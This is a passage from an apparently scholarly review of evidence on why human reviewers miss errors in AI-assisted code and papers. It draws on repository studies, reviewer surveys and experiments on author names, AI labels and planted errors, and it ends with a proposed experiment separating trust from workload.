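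Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, separated pull requests by the kind of account that opened them. Among merged AI-assisted requests opened from a person's account, 79% had no comment or review from another person, compared with 20% of human-only requests. Among requests opened from a bot account, only 1.3% had no comment from a person. Part of this gap comes from the counting method, because the developer who assigned the task counts as an outside reviewer when the agent uses its own account, but as the author when the agent uses the developer's account.

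Gao and colleagues also found that people who had not written any of the project's existing code got 87% of their merged AI-assisted requests through without outside comment, compared with 61% for the project's main contributors. Reviewers who relied on reputation would comment less on the main contributors' requests. But many of these newcomers may not have been strangers to the project. In the Claude Code data, even authors with no public connection to a project merged 94% of their requests themselves, which requires merge rights.

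Developers who merge their own agents' work have no colleague to trust, like lawyers who file AI-drafted briefs alone. Some of these developers may have checked the code themselves without recording that they did.

Whether a developer's check of an agent's code counts as review depends on who is considered the author. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the developer who ran the agent provides a second check if the agent is the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent is a tool. In their sample of 2,860 public projects, the pull request's author was the only person in the discussion for 40% of merged agent-written requests and 22% of human-written ones. Someone else took part in 25% of the agent-written requests and 48% of the human-written ones.

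The same team found that the share of merged agent-written requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, close to the steady rate of 14% for human-written requests. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that the data Duma and colleagues used end on 1 August 2025, so their 61% describes an early period. Agarwal and colleagues count a developer's comments on their own request as review, so the decline does not necessarily mean that a second person checked more of the requests.

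### Courtesy, automation or low stakes

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research on 659,501 pull requests by human contributors, from before coding agents arrived, in which a contributor's history with a project and ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. Reviewers' trust in people they know could explain this, but experienced contributors may also write better code.

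Courtesy to authors is a weaker explanation for the newer data. If reviewers held back to spare colleagues, we would expect them to write more and harsher comments on agents' work than on human work. In the shared projects they wrote fewer, and Huang and colleagues found more anger and disgust in comments on human-written requests. Reviewers may still be polite to the developer who ran the agent, so the comparison does not rule out courtesy.

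The evidence for automation bias is mixed. According to Gao and colleagues' figures, developers merged 55% of the requests that bot accounts opened and 83% of human-only requests. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 17% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 57% of those from people. Neither result suggests that developers generally accept whatever a machine produces, though the machines' work may have been worse.

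Trust in agents may grow with use. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of their reviews to 37% in the second. Their comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise, so these reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

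This rise in approvals is the best evidence here that reviewers came to trust the agents more, but Yu and colleagues could not measure whether the agents' code had improved, which would justify more approvals. A growing backlog may also have contributed, since the median time reviewers took to respond rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined the wording of the comments and found no steady decline in technical detail or suggestions for improvement.

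Some developers may skip review because a mistake would do little harm. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among projects that merged some work unreviewed, 69% of agent-written changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of agent-written bug fixes. For human-written work, the unreviewed share ranged only from 8% to 14%. This suggests that developers choose which agent-written changes to read based on risk. Low risk cannot explain all the skipped reviews, because most agent-written pull requests were not of a trivial type. In the data that Duma and colleagues used, 43% added features, 24% fixed bugs and only 12% changed documentation.

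### Silent reading, hidden AI use and private code

A maintainer who studies a change for an hour and merges it without comment leaves less evidence of review than one who types "lgtm" without reading it. A merge by an automated account does not rule out human involvement. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) identifies 54 such merges among 29,585 requests. In 33 of them a person had already finished reviewing, and the other 21 may have followed rules that people set up in advance. Comment counts do not show how many faults reviewers missed, since fewer comments may mean less checking or fewer faults. Repositories also do not record what standards reviewers applied, so finding out requires asking them.

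Undisclosed AI use makes the comparison with human work less reliable. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 requests that were labelled as human in the dataset but that automated agents had created, about one in six of the original human sample. They could recognise these only from account names and descriptions that mentioned an AI tool. If a developer pastes in a model's code without saying so, researchers cannot identify the request, and it stays in the human group. Such requests are the closest match to a junior lawyer's AI-drafted brief, because the reviewer believes a colleague wrote the work.

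Researchers also cannot see private company code, so all these findings come from public projects. In a company, author and reviewer often belong to the same team and review each other's changes every week. Courtesy and reputation may well matter more there than between strangers on GitHub.

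## What reviewers say about trust, courtesy and reciprocity

Surveys and interviews can cover things that a repository does not record, such as how far a reviewer trusted the author and what would have made them look more closely. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. They recruited respondents by emailing developers found through public projects and by advertising on LinkedIn. About half of the respondents said they had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

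### Lower trust in AI-written code

Respondents answered matched questions about requests from human developers and requests generated mainly by AI. For one question, they rated how much they initially trusted the code to be correct, from very low to very high. Of the respondents, 64.9% trusted AI-generated requests less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted the two equally, and 10.9% trusted AI-generated requests more.

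| Answer | Human-written requests | AI-written requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stop reviewing if it is unclear who is responsible for the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

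The question about doubt described a part of the change that was probably correct but the reviewer could not verify in time. Respondents were more than twice as likely to block an AI-written request in that situation. They also relied less on tests as a reason to approve. Some said that AI-generated tests can be shallow, so reviewers have to check them too.

Other habits stayed much the same. Respondents chose about three ways of verifying difficult logic whether a request was human-written or AI-written, and half gave the same main reason for approving both. Weak or missing tests would make 48% stop reviewing a human-written request and 47% stop reviewing an AI-written one. Respondents worried more about whether anybody could answer for the code when it was AI-written. One pointed out that a reviewer can usually discuss a human-written change with its author.

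*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) suggests a reason for the lower trust. Reviewers can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, but a language model's competence is uneven, so a good record on one kind of task is weaker evidence of how well it will do on another.

Few respondents said they trusted AI more than people, which is evidence against automation bias as a conscious attitude, but reviewers may still have a bias they don't notice. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the question about human-written requests always came first and the AI version followed on the same page, which encouraged respondents to contrast the two. Some may have pictured a colleague's small fix when answering the first question and a stranger's large AI-generated change when answering the second.

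### AI use hidden behind a trusted name

If reviewers trust code less when they know an AI wrote it, assuming the author was competent and diligent should do the most harm when they don't know. When a developer submits a model's code as their own, reviewers trust it as they would a person's work.

In the survey, 77.9% of respondents said that the author's track record influenced their initial trust in human-written requests. Trusting the author's reasoning was one of the ways 52.6% said they verified difficult logic, although this checks the code only against the author's word. Only 15.0% said they would trust an AI's output if the tests passed. These last two figures are not strictly comparable, since only the AI option mentions tests.

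Taken at face value, the answers about doubt roughly indicate how hiding AI use could affect reviewers' decisions. Of 100 reviewers with the same unresolved doubt about the same code, about 44 would block it if they knew an AI had written it, and about 19 if they believed a person had. Five or 6 would approve it and record the doubt if they knew an AI had written it, and about 20 if they believed a person had.

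That is an inference from two separate questions, because the survey did not ask about undisclosed AI use. A second paper from the same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, also complicates the argument. Rahman and colleagues sorted written answers about how reviewers communicate over AI-written requests. About a quarter of the 195 usable answers described similar standards, no change or easier communication, typically when a trusted person took responsibility for the AI's output. For these reviewers, knowing that a trusted colleague is responsible may restore much of the trust that disclosure removes. They could then presume that the colleague was diligent and miss errors, even when they know that the colleague used AI.

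Hiding AI use also does not always work. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, found that developers described signs they had learned to recognise, such as emojis in code comments and comments on every step. But one wrote of a comment that "smells like AI but I just can't prove it". Such a reviewer has to choose between checking privately and raising a suspicion that may insult an innocent colleague. Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness would predict that many keep the suspicion to themselves.

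A direct test would give reviewers the same code under different names or labels. Such experiments have so far had mixed results.

### The implicit contract of review

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* treats review as an implicit social contract in which contributors make their changes reviewable by keeping them small, explaining them and testing them, and reviewers give their attention, and often advice, in return. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a request lacks an explanation, adequate checks or a responsible owner.

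A question about visible effort received 128 usable written answers. In 57% of them, respondents said they were more willing to spend time, explain their reasoning or teach when the author had clearly worked on the change. In 45%, they said they treated requests that looked like raw AI output as something to audit and were less interested in helping the author. One respondent thought it unfair for a tool to save the author ten minutes and take up an hour of the reviewer's time. In 17%, respondents said that how someone produced the code should not matter.

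Respondents said that, if anything, they gave hard-working authors more attention, so this kind of reciprocity does not mean letting errors pass as a favour. The risk is that reviewers mistake AI-generated polish for hard work and give patient, detailed advice without verifying anything.

Before starting a detailed review of AI-written work, 66.5% of respondents wanted automated tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same conditions whoever or whatever had written the code. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague, generic description that seemed to come from an AI.

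Passing the automated tests was often not enough for a change to be accepted without further explanation. The survey asked how likely respondents were to accept eight kinds of change on that basis. The gap between human-written and AI-written changes was widest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. There, 52.3% were likely to accept a human-written version and 19.7% an AI-written one. For routine cleanup, the figures were 86.2% and 73.6%. Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship because the AI version of the question put more emphasis on human explanation and was again asked second.

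Respondents may also have set these conditions to limit the time they spend reviewing. Of those surveyed, 77.8% said they had more requests to review since AI-written ones became common. A reviewer with a long queue has reason to demand a clear description from everyone, including people they trust.

### Newcomers and bluntness

Newcomers are most exposed to these conditions because they have no record with the project. Of the survey's respondents, 80.8% said they would treat a newcomer's request differently in some way if they suspected that the person had used AI and had little intention of staying. More than half (55.6%) would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change before reviewing it, and 33.1% would hold it to a higher standard than an established contributor's work. Only 12.6% would close a request because it looked like unmodified AI output.

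Newcomers could still earn trust through what they did during the review. A professional response to the first comments mattered a lot to 82.4% of respondents and evidence of testing to 81.2%, but an active GitHub profile to only 23.4%. Judging newcomers this way gives reviewers evidence of diligence that a profile cannot provide, but it also means that established colleagues may not have to show the same diligence to be trusted.

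Projects may treat contributors more harshly than individual reviewers say they would. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, which estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. They also cite research on project policies in which aggressively closing requests was the most common countermeasure. The difference may arise because overloaded projects need stricter rules than any one reviewer would choose, or because respondents wanted to sound welcoming.

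Some respondents said that AI authorship freed them from courtesy. One wrote that reviewing people's work takes empathy and explanation, but that with AI-written work "I can be totally blunt". Of the 195 answers about communication, 28% described a more direct or less instructive tone. This supports the idea that reviewers soften criticism to protect a colleague's feelings. It seems to conflict with the repository data, where comments on human-written requests more often showed anger or disgust, but a curt instruction to an agent may be classified as neutral. Neither the survey nor the repository data shows that politeness stops reviewers from checking the code, rather than just changing how they report what they find.

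### Accountability when an AI reviews the work

An AI can also review a person's code. Adam Alami, Victor Vadmand Jensen and Neil Ernst studied this in *Accountability in Code Review* (2025), using 16 interviews and focus groups that simulated reviews. As Rahman and colleagues summarise it, peer review can turn an engineer's individual sense of responsibility into a collective one. The author answers to the reviewer for the quality of the code, and the reviewer shares responsibility for accepting it. A language model cannot share responsibility in this way. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) adds that AI review lacks the social validation that produces a feeling of shared ownership.

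For *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), Alami, Cassee and colleagues asked 20 software engineers to submit code they had written. Two or three other participants reviewed each submission. The researchers interviewed its author about the comments, then showed them ChatGPT's review of the same code. Fifteen of the engineers returned for a second interview, where they saw AI reviews closer to the format they had said they preferred.

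Criticism from peers provoked stronger feelings, both good and bad, than ChatGPT's comments did. Engineers dealt with negative comments by reinterpreting them, talking them over with the reviewer, avoiding them or becoming defensive. They also adjusted their responses to suit their relationship with the reviewer and the team's habits. ChatGPT's consistently polite comments took less emotional effort to handle. Its first reviews took more mental effort because they were long and sometimes missed the context, but engineers found later ones easier when they were concise and clear.

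An AI reviewer could make courtesy less of a problem, since it has no friendship to protect or favour to return. But the author would also lose a colleague they did not want to let down. If the author passes on AI-written code and an AI approves it, nobody has had to take responsibility for checking it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that mutual accountability between author and reviewer weakens in a similar way when an AI writes the work and the human contributor only prompts it.

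The study is too small to show how common these reactions are. It also concerns how authors receive criticism, so it is only indirect evidence of why a reviewer would leave a colleague's work unchecked. The participants knew which comments came from ChatGPT, which may have affected their reactions.

### Complaints about colleagues' AI-written work

Baltes and colleagues studied what developers wrote without being prompted by researchers. In September 2025 they searched Reddit and Hacker News for the phrase "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated content, and analysed 1,154 posts. They used an AI tool to help sort the posts by theme, and one of the researchers then checked every label.

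Reviewers complained that colleagues saved time by leaving the thinking to them. One felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". If that reviewer was right, the author had not read the code and it was a mistake to presume diligence, though the author may not have meant to deceive anyone. Baltes and colleagues note that slop can come from contributions made in good faith.

The posts also suggest that workload matters. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each with one reviewer per request. A reviewer who spent three hours a week on reviews, the median among Dorner and colleagues' respondents, would have about seven minutes for each request. Even a suspicious reviewer would have little time to read a large change.

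Some developers confronted their colleagues. One asked colleagues who had submitted a request whether they knew what their code did, and refused to approve it when they did not. Others described team rules that made the question less personal, such as requiring authors to review their own code first or walk a colleague through it. Many posters agreed that code belongs to the person who submits it, even if an AI wrote it.

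The search phrase selected people who already disliked AI-generated work, so the posts cannot show how many reviewers feel this way, or how many people complained online but said nothing to the colleague concerned. Office workers have a similar complaint about "workslop", a term Niederhoffer and colleagues coined for AI-generated content that destroys productivity.

In a survey, Xu and colleagues asked researchers whether they reported suspicious or clearly fake references that they found in published papers, and 44.4% said they verified the reference privately or ignored it. Courtesy might explain some of this silence, as might the trouble of reporting or doubt that anyone would act on a report.

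### Academic referees and the author's job

In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked referees why they leave citations unchecked. They interviewed 12 researchers and surveyed 203 who had experience of peer review and had published at a large conference on human-computer interaction or AI. They focused on checking whether a cited source supports the claim attached to it, which takes longer than checking whether the source exists.

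The interviewees tended to presume citations were sound until something looked wrong, much as Levine's truth-default theory predicts. One said finding a mistake would change their view of the whole paper. Another thought checking the literature was mainly the author's responsibility. A third opened references mostly to learn about the research, as the special master in *Lacey* did when he discovered the false cases.

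Survey respondents could choose several answers from a list when asked, "What challenges do you face when verifying inline citations?" Lack of time was the most common answer (87.7%), followed by difficulty finding the relevant passage (63.1%). These answers are good evidence that checking is a burden. They are weak evidence against the idea that referees presume authors were diligent, because the list contained obstacles to checking, and a referee who trusts the authors may not check enough to encounter them.

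Respondents who considered citations more trustworthy also reported checking more of them, the reverse of what we would expect if trust were the main reason for not checking. Each step up in trust went with about 43% higher odds of reporting more thorough checking. Referees who check many citations may have learned that most are sound, or people who care about citations may give high answers to both questions. The survey measured everything at once, so it cannot separate these possibilities.

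The evidence more clearly supports the idea that referees do not know what their job includes. Fang and colleagues read the guidelines of six conferences and found that only one encouraged referees to look up citations. Of the 188 respondents who consulted guidelines, 95 said they had never seen citation checking mentioned explicitly, and only 14 had seen detailed instructions. Respondents who were more aware of such guidance reported more citation checking. Conscientious referees may be more likely both to notice instructions and to check citations, so the guidance may not have caused the difference.

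### Claimed checking and actual checking

All these respondents chose to take part, and people with strong opinions about AI or more time to spare may have been more likely to answer. Only about 4% of the human-computer interaction researchers and about 3% of the AI researchers whom Fang and colleagues invited completed the survey. Rahman and colleagues could not calculate a response rate because they do not know how many people saw the LinkedIn notice.

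People also tend to overstate how careful they are. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 86.7% of AI users said they always verified AI-supplied references, even ones that looked perfect. Yet 41.5% of all respondents admitted to copying reference entries from the internet without checking them. Both answers could be true, since only the first concerns AI-generated references, but Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents exaggerated their diligence.

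The code survey has a similar problem. In it, 61.1% of respondents said they required more evidence for AI-written requests than for human-written ones, but the repository data show little sign of this. People wrote fewer review comments on agent-written requests than on human-written ones in the same projects. Some reviewers may have checked without commenting, and others may apply their stated standards only to the requests they decide to review.

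Stated trust and recorded approvals also relate differently to experience. In the survey, people who had reviewed many AI-written requests distrusted them almost as much as people who had reviewed few. But the GitHub reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed approved a larger share of agent-written requests as they gained experience. This may be because the two studies covered different people, but reviewers may also become more lenient without noticing, which a survey would not reveal.

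## Experiments on names, labels and planted errors

An experiment can reveal leniency that reviewers do not notice in themselves. The researcher gives reviewers the same work but randomly varies what each learns about its author. If their verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, that information caused the difference. Researchers have varied the author's name and, more recently, a label stating whether a person or an AI wrote some code. Others have planted errors in a manuscript and counted how many the referees reported.

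### A laureate, a novice and one manuscript

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how much an author's fame sways referees. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42, had written a finance paper together. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to referee it, showing each of them only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. Smith and Inoua had not posted or presented the paper, so referees could not identify them by searching for its title.

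The cleanest comparison uses 313 reports from referees whose invitations did not name an author. They could see a name only after opening the manuscript, if one was given, so the name could not affect who agreed to referee.

| Author shown | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% |

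If a journal sent the paper to three such referees who judged it independently, the chance that none would recommend rejection would be 46% under Smith's name, 14% with no name and 4% under Inoua's.

Referees also answered six standard questions about the paper, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Smith's name raised the ratings on all six. Referees rated the data's support for the conclusions lower under Inoua's name than with no name, and higher under Smith's. They had both the data and the conclusions in front of them, so the name seems to have changed how they read the evidence as well as what they assumed about things they could not see.

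Huber and colleagues attribute the result to a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to things the rater knows less about. They think friendship and favours are unlikely explanations, because few referees can have known Smith personally and the authors never learned who wrote the reports. That leaves the presumption of competence as the most likely cause. Highly cited referees were swayed about as much as those with few citations.

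The experiment does not show that a famous name made referees miss errors, because no errors had been planted and there was no correct recommendation to compare theirs with. The referees who saw Smith's name may have been too lenient, or those who saw Inoua's may have been too harsh. A laureate's record is also some evidence about a paper, so giving it weight is not necessarily a mistake. The study used only one manuscript and an extreme contrast in fame, and the referees knew their reports would be part of a study, though not what it was testing.

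Other groups in the experiment saw the name in the invitation. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to referee a paper by Smith, 30.7% a paper with no name and 28.5% a paper by Inoua. Those who agreed knowing that Inoua was the author judged the paper more mildly than those who found out later. Programmers often choose which pull requests to review, so repository data may contain a similar effect. If those who choose a newcomer's request are inclined to be kind, the data will understate how much a lack of reputation matters.

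### Famous authors at a computer science conference

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran an experiment on 500 real submissions to a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups. Single-blind reviewers saw the authors' names and institutions, and double-blind reviewers did not. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group, although 47 papers received only three reviews.

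The team used the double-blind reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality. They then examined whether fame or affiliation helped to predict a favourable score from a single-blind reviewer, meaning a recommendation to accept. Leaving out four factors that had no significant effect, their fitted model is

odds of a favourable score = 0.16 × 2.23^q × 1.63^f × 1.58^u × 2.10^c

where q is the paper's quality in standard deviations from the average. The other exponents are 1 if the paper has a famous author (f), comes from a top university (u) or has an author at a top company (c), and 0 otherwise. A famous author was someone with at least three earlier papers at the conference and 100 publications overall.

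A paper of average quality with none of these advantages had odds of 0.16, or a 14% chance, of a favourable score. The chance rose to 21% if the paper had a famous author, or to 25% if it had an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook. Having an author at one of those companies improved a paper's chances almost as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in quality.

This study covers many more papers than the Nobel experiment, but its comparison is less well controlled. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and single-blind reviewers favoured top universities and companies when they bid, so their later scores may partly reflect who chose which paper. The quality measure is also noisy, since two double-blind reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers, the measure will miss some of that quality, and the missed quality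 will appear in the model as an effect of fame.

Single-blind reviews averaged 2,073 characters and double-blind reviews 2,061. Reviewers who knew the authors' names therefore wrote about as much overall, which counts against the idea that they stopped reading carefully. But the averages cover all authors, so reviews of famous people's papers could still have been shorter.

Older experiments give mixed evidence on how much names matter. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve papers from prestigious institutions, under invented names and affiliations, to the journals that had already published them. Three were recognised. Referees rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the method. The original referees may have overlooked those flaws because of the authors' standing, or referees may simply disagree a great deal. The experiment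 cannot distinguish between these explanations because Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names.

Okike and colleagues sent an orthopaedics journal's referees a made-up study attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 who completed a review, those who could see the names were more favourable. Rebecca Blank's experiment at the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at the top institutions gained no significant advantage when referees could see who they were, although those at middling ones did better. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little sign that an author's country or university affected how researchers rated abstracts. A referee may learn much less from a university's name than from a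 laureate's.

None of these experiments involved a close colleague. The nearest evidence comes from *The present and future of peer review*, a survey of research on refereeing, which reports that referees give more positive decisions to authors who share their gender, country or scientific lineage (for example, training in the same line of researchers). This association is observational, and people with the same training may also agree about what good work looks like.

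All this work was also written by people, and a colleague's good reputation is weaker evidence about a draft that an AI wrote. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more confident that it was secure. A colleague could therefore sincerely vouch for weaker work.

### Errors planted in medical manuscripts

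To find out how many errors referees miss, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's referees. They hid the authors' names from some referees and asked some to sign their reports. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the names nor asking for signatures significantly changed that number.

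Referees who could not see the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, so these names, unlike Smith's, appear to have hurt the paper. More importantly, the referees' recommendations changed while the number of weaknesses they reported did not. This is a reason for caution about *Nobel and novice*, because the referees who were kind to Smith may have noticed just as many faults as the others and weighed them differently.

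Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested whether training helps referees find errors, and found only a slight effect. They randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* referees to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. Referees found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two.

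Adding referees still leaves many weaknesses unreported. If each referee has a one-in-four chance of reporting any given weakness and they work independently, three referees will together report about 58% of the weaknesses (1 − 0.75³). The true share is probably lower, because some weaknesses are easier to spot than others and referees tend to find the same ones.

The trials counted only the errors that referees reported, so they may understate how many the referees noticed. A referee who finds a fatal flaw early has little reason to list the rest. But in the trial by Schroter and colleagues, referees who recommended rejection reported more errors than the others, so stopping early cannot fully explain the unreported errors. Both trials took place at a single medical journal, and in the earlier one almost half the referees never sent a report.

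Referees missed most of these planted errors long before language models existed, whether or not they knew who the author was. So when an error survives review of an AI-drafted paper, neither AI nor a trusted name is needed to explain it. Most of the planted errors were flaws of method that a careful reader could find from the manuscript alone. Limited time, limited expertise or a narrow view of the referee's job explains these misses better than a presumption of good faith does.

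People usually discover a hallucinated citation only when they look for the source. Referees in the trials reported about a quarter of the flaws in the text. They would probably report even fewer flaws that require a search, though this is a guess, since the trials didn't measure it. Training referees to read more critically would probably do little about false citations, because critical reading does not reveal whether a source exists.

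### Code labelled as human or AI

Developers say they trust AI-written code less than human-written code. If this distrust makes them check code more carefully when it is labeled as AI-written, they should miss fewer errors. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, would make them miss more.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to each review a set of code changes and accept or reject a proposed revision, a small edit made in response to a reviewer's comment. The code was either simple or complex, the label attributed the revision to a person or an AI, and the revision was either correct or incorrect. The researchers could therefore count how often participants accepted an incorrect revision and how often they rejected a correct one.

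Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and it did not clearly matter more for complex code than for simple code. The complexity result supports explanations based on mental effort, since someone who finds code hard to follow may accept a plausible suggestion because checking it takes too long.

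The result about labels is harder to interpret. The 385 participants were divided between two labels, so each group had about 190 people. If around half of each group made a given mistake, the smallest difference an experiment of that size could reliably detect would be about 14 percentage points, or more if only some participants saw an incorrect revision. A moderate effect could therefore have gone unnoticed. Opposite reactions might also have cancelled out, with some people checking the AI's work more closely and others trusting it more. The experiment is evidence against a large effect of labels in general, but it does not test trust in a particular person, because the human label did not name a colleague whose record the participant knew.

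Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, used deception to isolate the effect of a label. They recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals and showed them four real security flaws in Java programs, each with one patch written by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both patches passed the relevant tests. Participants chose the better patch and explained why. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the patches, and let them choose again. They analysed the answers of 93 people, after removing those who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks.

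The table gives the number of times participants abandoned their first choice.

| Participants | Told a person wrote their choice | Told an AI wrote their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6%) | 30 of 158 (19%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| All | 12 of 186 (6%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |

Overall, the odds of switching were three times as high when participants believed an AI had written the patch they had chosen, which is the reverse of automation bias. Participants still kept the supposedly AI-written patch 83% of the time. In 73% of their second explanations, they did not comment on who had written the patches.

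The professionals showed no effect, but there were too few of them to rule one out. If they had reacted like the students, we would expect about five switches away from supposedly AI-written patches instead of two, and a gap that small can easily arise by chance. Survey evidence also gives some reason to doubt that experience explains the difference between the groups. Rahman and colleagues found that experienced code reviewers wanted extra explanation of AI-generated changes about as much as less experienced ones did.

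The researchers had checked by hand that the patches could fix the flaws, so switching choices in this experiment was not a mistake. The results therefore measure preference, not whether a label helps people catch bad code. Asking participants to choose again right after revealing the author may also have hinted that they should reconsider. The statistical test treated all 372 choices as independent, although each person made four of them.

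Security came up in 49% of the students' explanations of their first choice but 27% of the professionals', who wrote more about whether the code was easy to understand. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken security for granted because they knew the patches had already passed tests. If so, they presumed the earlier testing was diligent and paid less attention to security, which is sensible only if the tests were thorough. This explanation is speculative, and the researchers did not ask the professionals about it.

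An earlier laboratory study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that labels can change behaviour. They asked 28 students to check and repair code written by a language model, but told only some of them where it came from. Those who were not told often did not realise that a model had written it. Rahman and colleagues report that telling students the source increased some forms of checking and improved performance. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that students who were told searched and verified more and had a higher workload.

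We would expect this if people normally presume that a human author was careful. But the sample was small, the code came from a much weaker generation of models, and the task was to repair code. People who know that something needs fixing have more reason to search for errors than a reviewer who can simply approve the code. In an earlier experiment, Yu Huang, Kevin Leach and colleagues (2020) had 37 students review pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted slightly fewer of those labelled as a machine's work, though the machine was an automated repair tool from before language models.

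The experiments are consistent with each other if labels affect attitudes and effort more than accuracy. People who know that an AI wrote the code may like it less and search more, but still accept about as many wrong revisions if the code is too complex for them to judge. The studies also used different tasks, so the apparent pattern may not be real.

### Conditions these experiments leave out

None of the experiments described above recreates the cases that matter most here, in which a colleague whom the reviewer knows passes on false AI-generated material in good faith. Huber and colleagues varied a name but planted no errors. Godlee and colleagues did both, but their referees knew the authors at most by reputation. Singh and colleagues tested labels and errors, but the work did not come from a trusted person. Iannone and colleagues included no errors for participants to find.

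The experiments also put little emphasis on workload. Complexity makes code harder to judge, but a reviewer can also be short of time when the changes are easy, for example with thirty to review in an hour. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled studies of how reviewers think.

Such studies are difficult to run in real workplaces for practical and ethical reasons. Tomkins and colleagues set two rules for the experiment at their conference: it must not change a paper's chance of acceptance, and the organisers must not lie to anyone. To follow these rules, they ended the experiment before the reviewers' discussion and the final decisions. Planting a false case in a colleague's brief would break the second rule and might damage the colleague's reputation. The colleague would have to agree in advance, and someone would have to remove the false case before the brief was sent out.

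### Separating trust from workload

A suitable experiment would give lawyers the same short brief to approve, or programmers the same pull request, and independently vary the supposed author and the time available. Half the reviewers would believe that a colleague they had worked with for years wrote it, and half that a stranger in another office did. Half of each group would have ample time, and the rest would have half as long and several other documents to finish.

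Each document would contain two kinds of error. Any attentive reader could find a visible error, such as two dates that contradict each other. Reviewers would find a hidden error, such as an invented case or a function that fails when run, only by verifying the work. The software would record which sources reviewers opened and which tests they ran, so the researchers would not have to rely on what reviewers said they had checked.

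Additional groups would either be told explicitly to open every source or be given text labeled as AI-drafted. With these groups included, the rival explanations predict different results.

| Main cause of missed errors | Known colleague instead of stranger | Less time | Instruction to open every source | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed diligence | More hidden errors missed | Little change | Fewer hidden errors missed | Fewer hidden errors missed |
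| Workload | Little change | More errors of both kinds missed | Little change if time is short | Little change |
| Unclear duty | Little change | Little change | Fewer hidden errors missed | Little change |
| Automation bias | Little change | Little change | Fewer hidden errors missed | More errors missed |

Trust and workload can also combine. Reviewers might check everyone's sources when they have time but, when they are busy, skip the check only for people they trust. In the experiment, the colleague's name would then have a large effect under time pressure and hardly any without it. Asking which of the two causes is to blame would be misleading, because removing either one would solve much of the problem.

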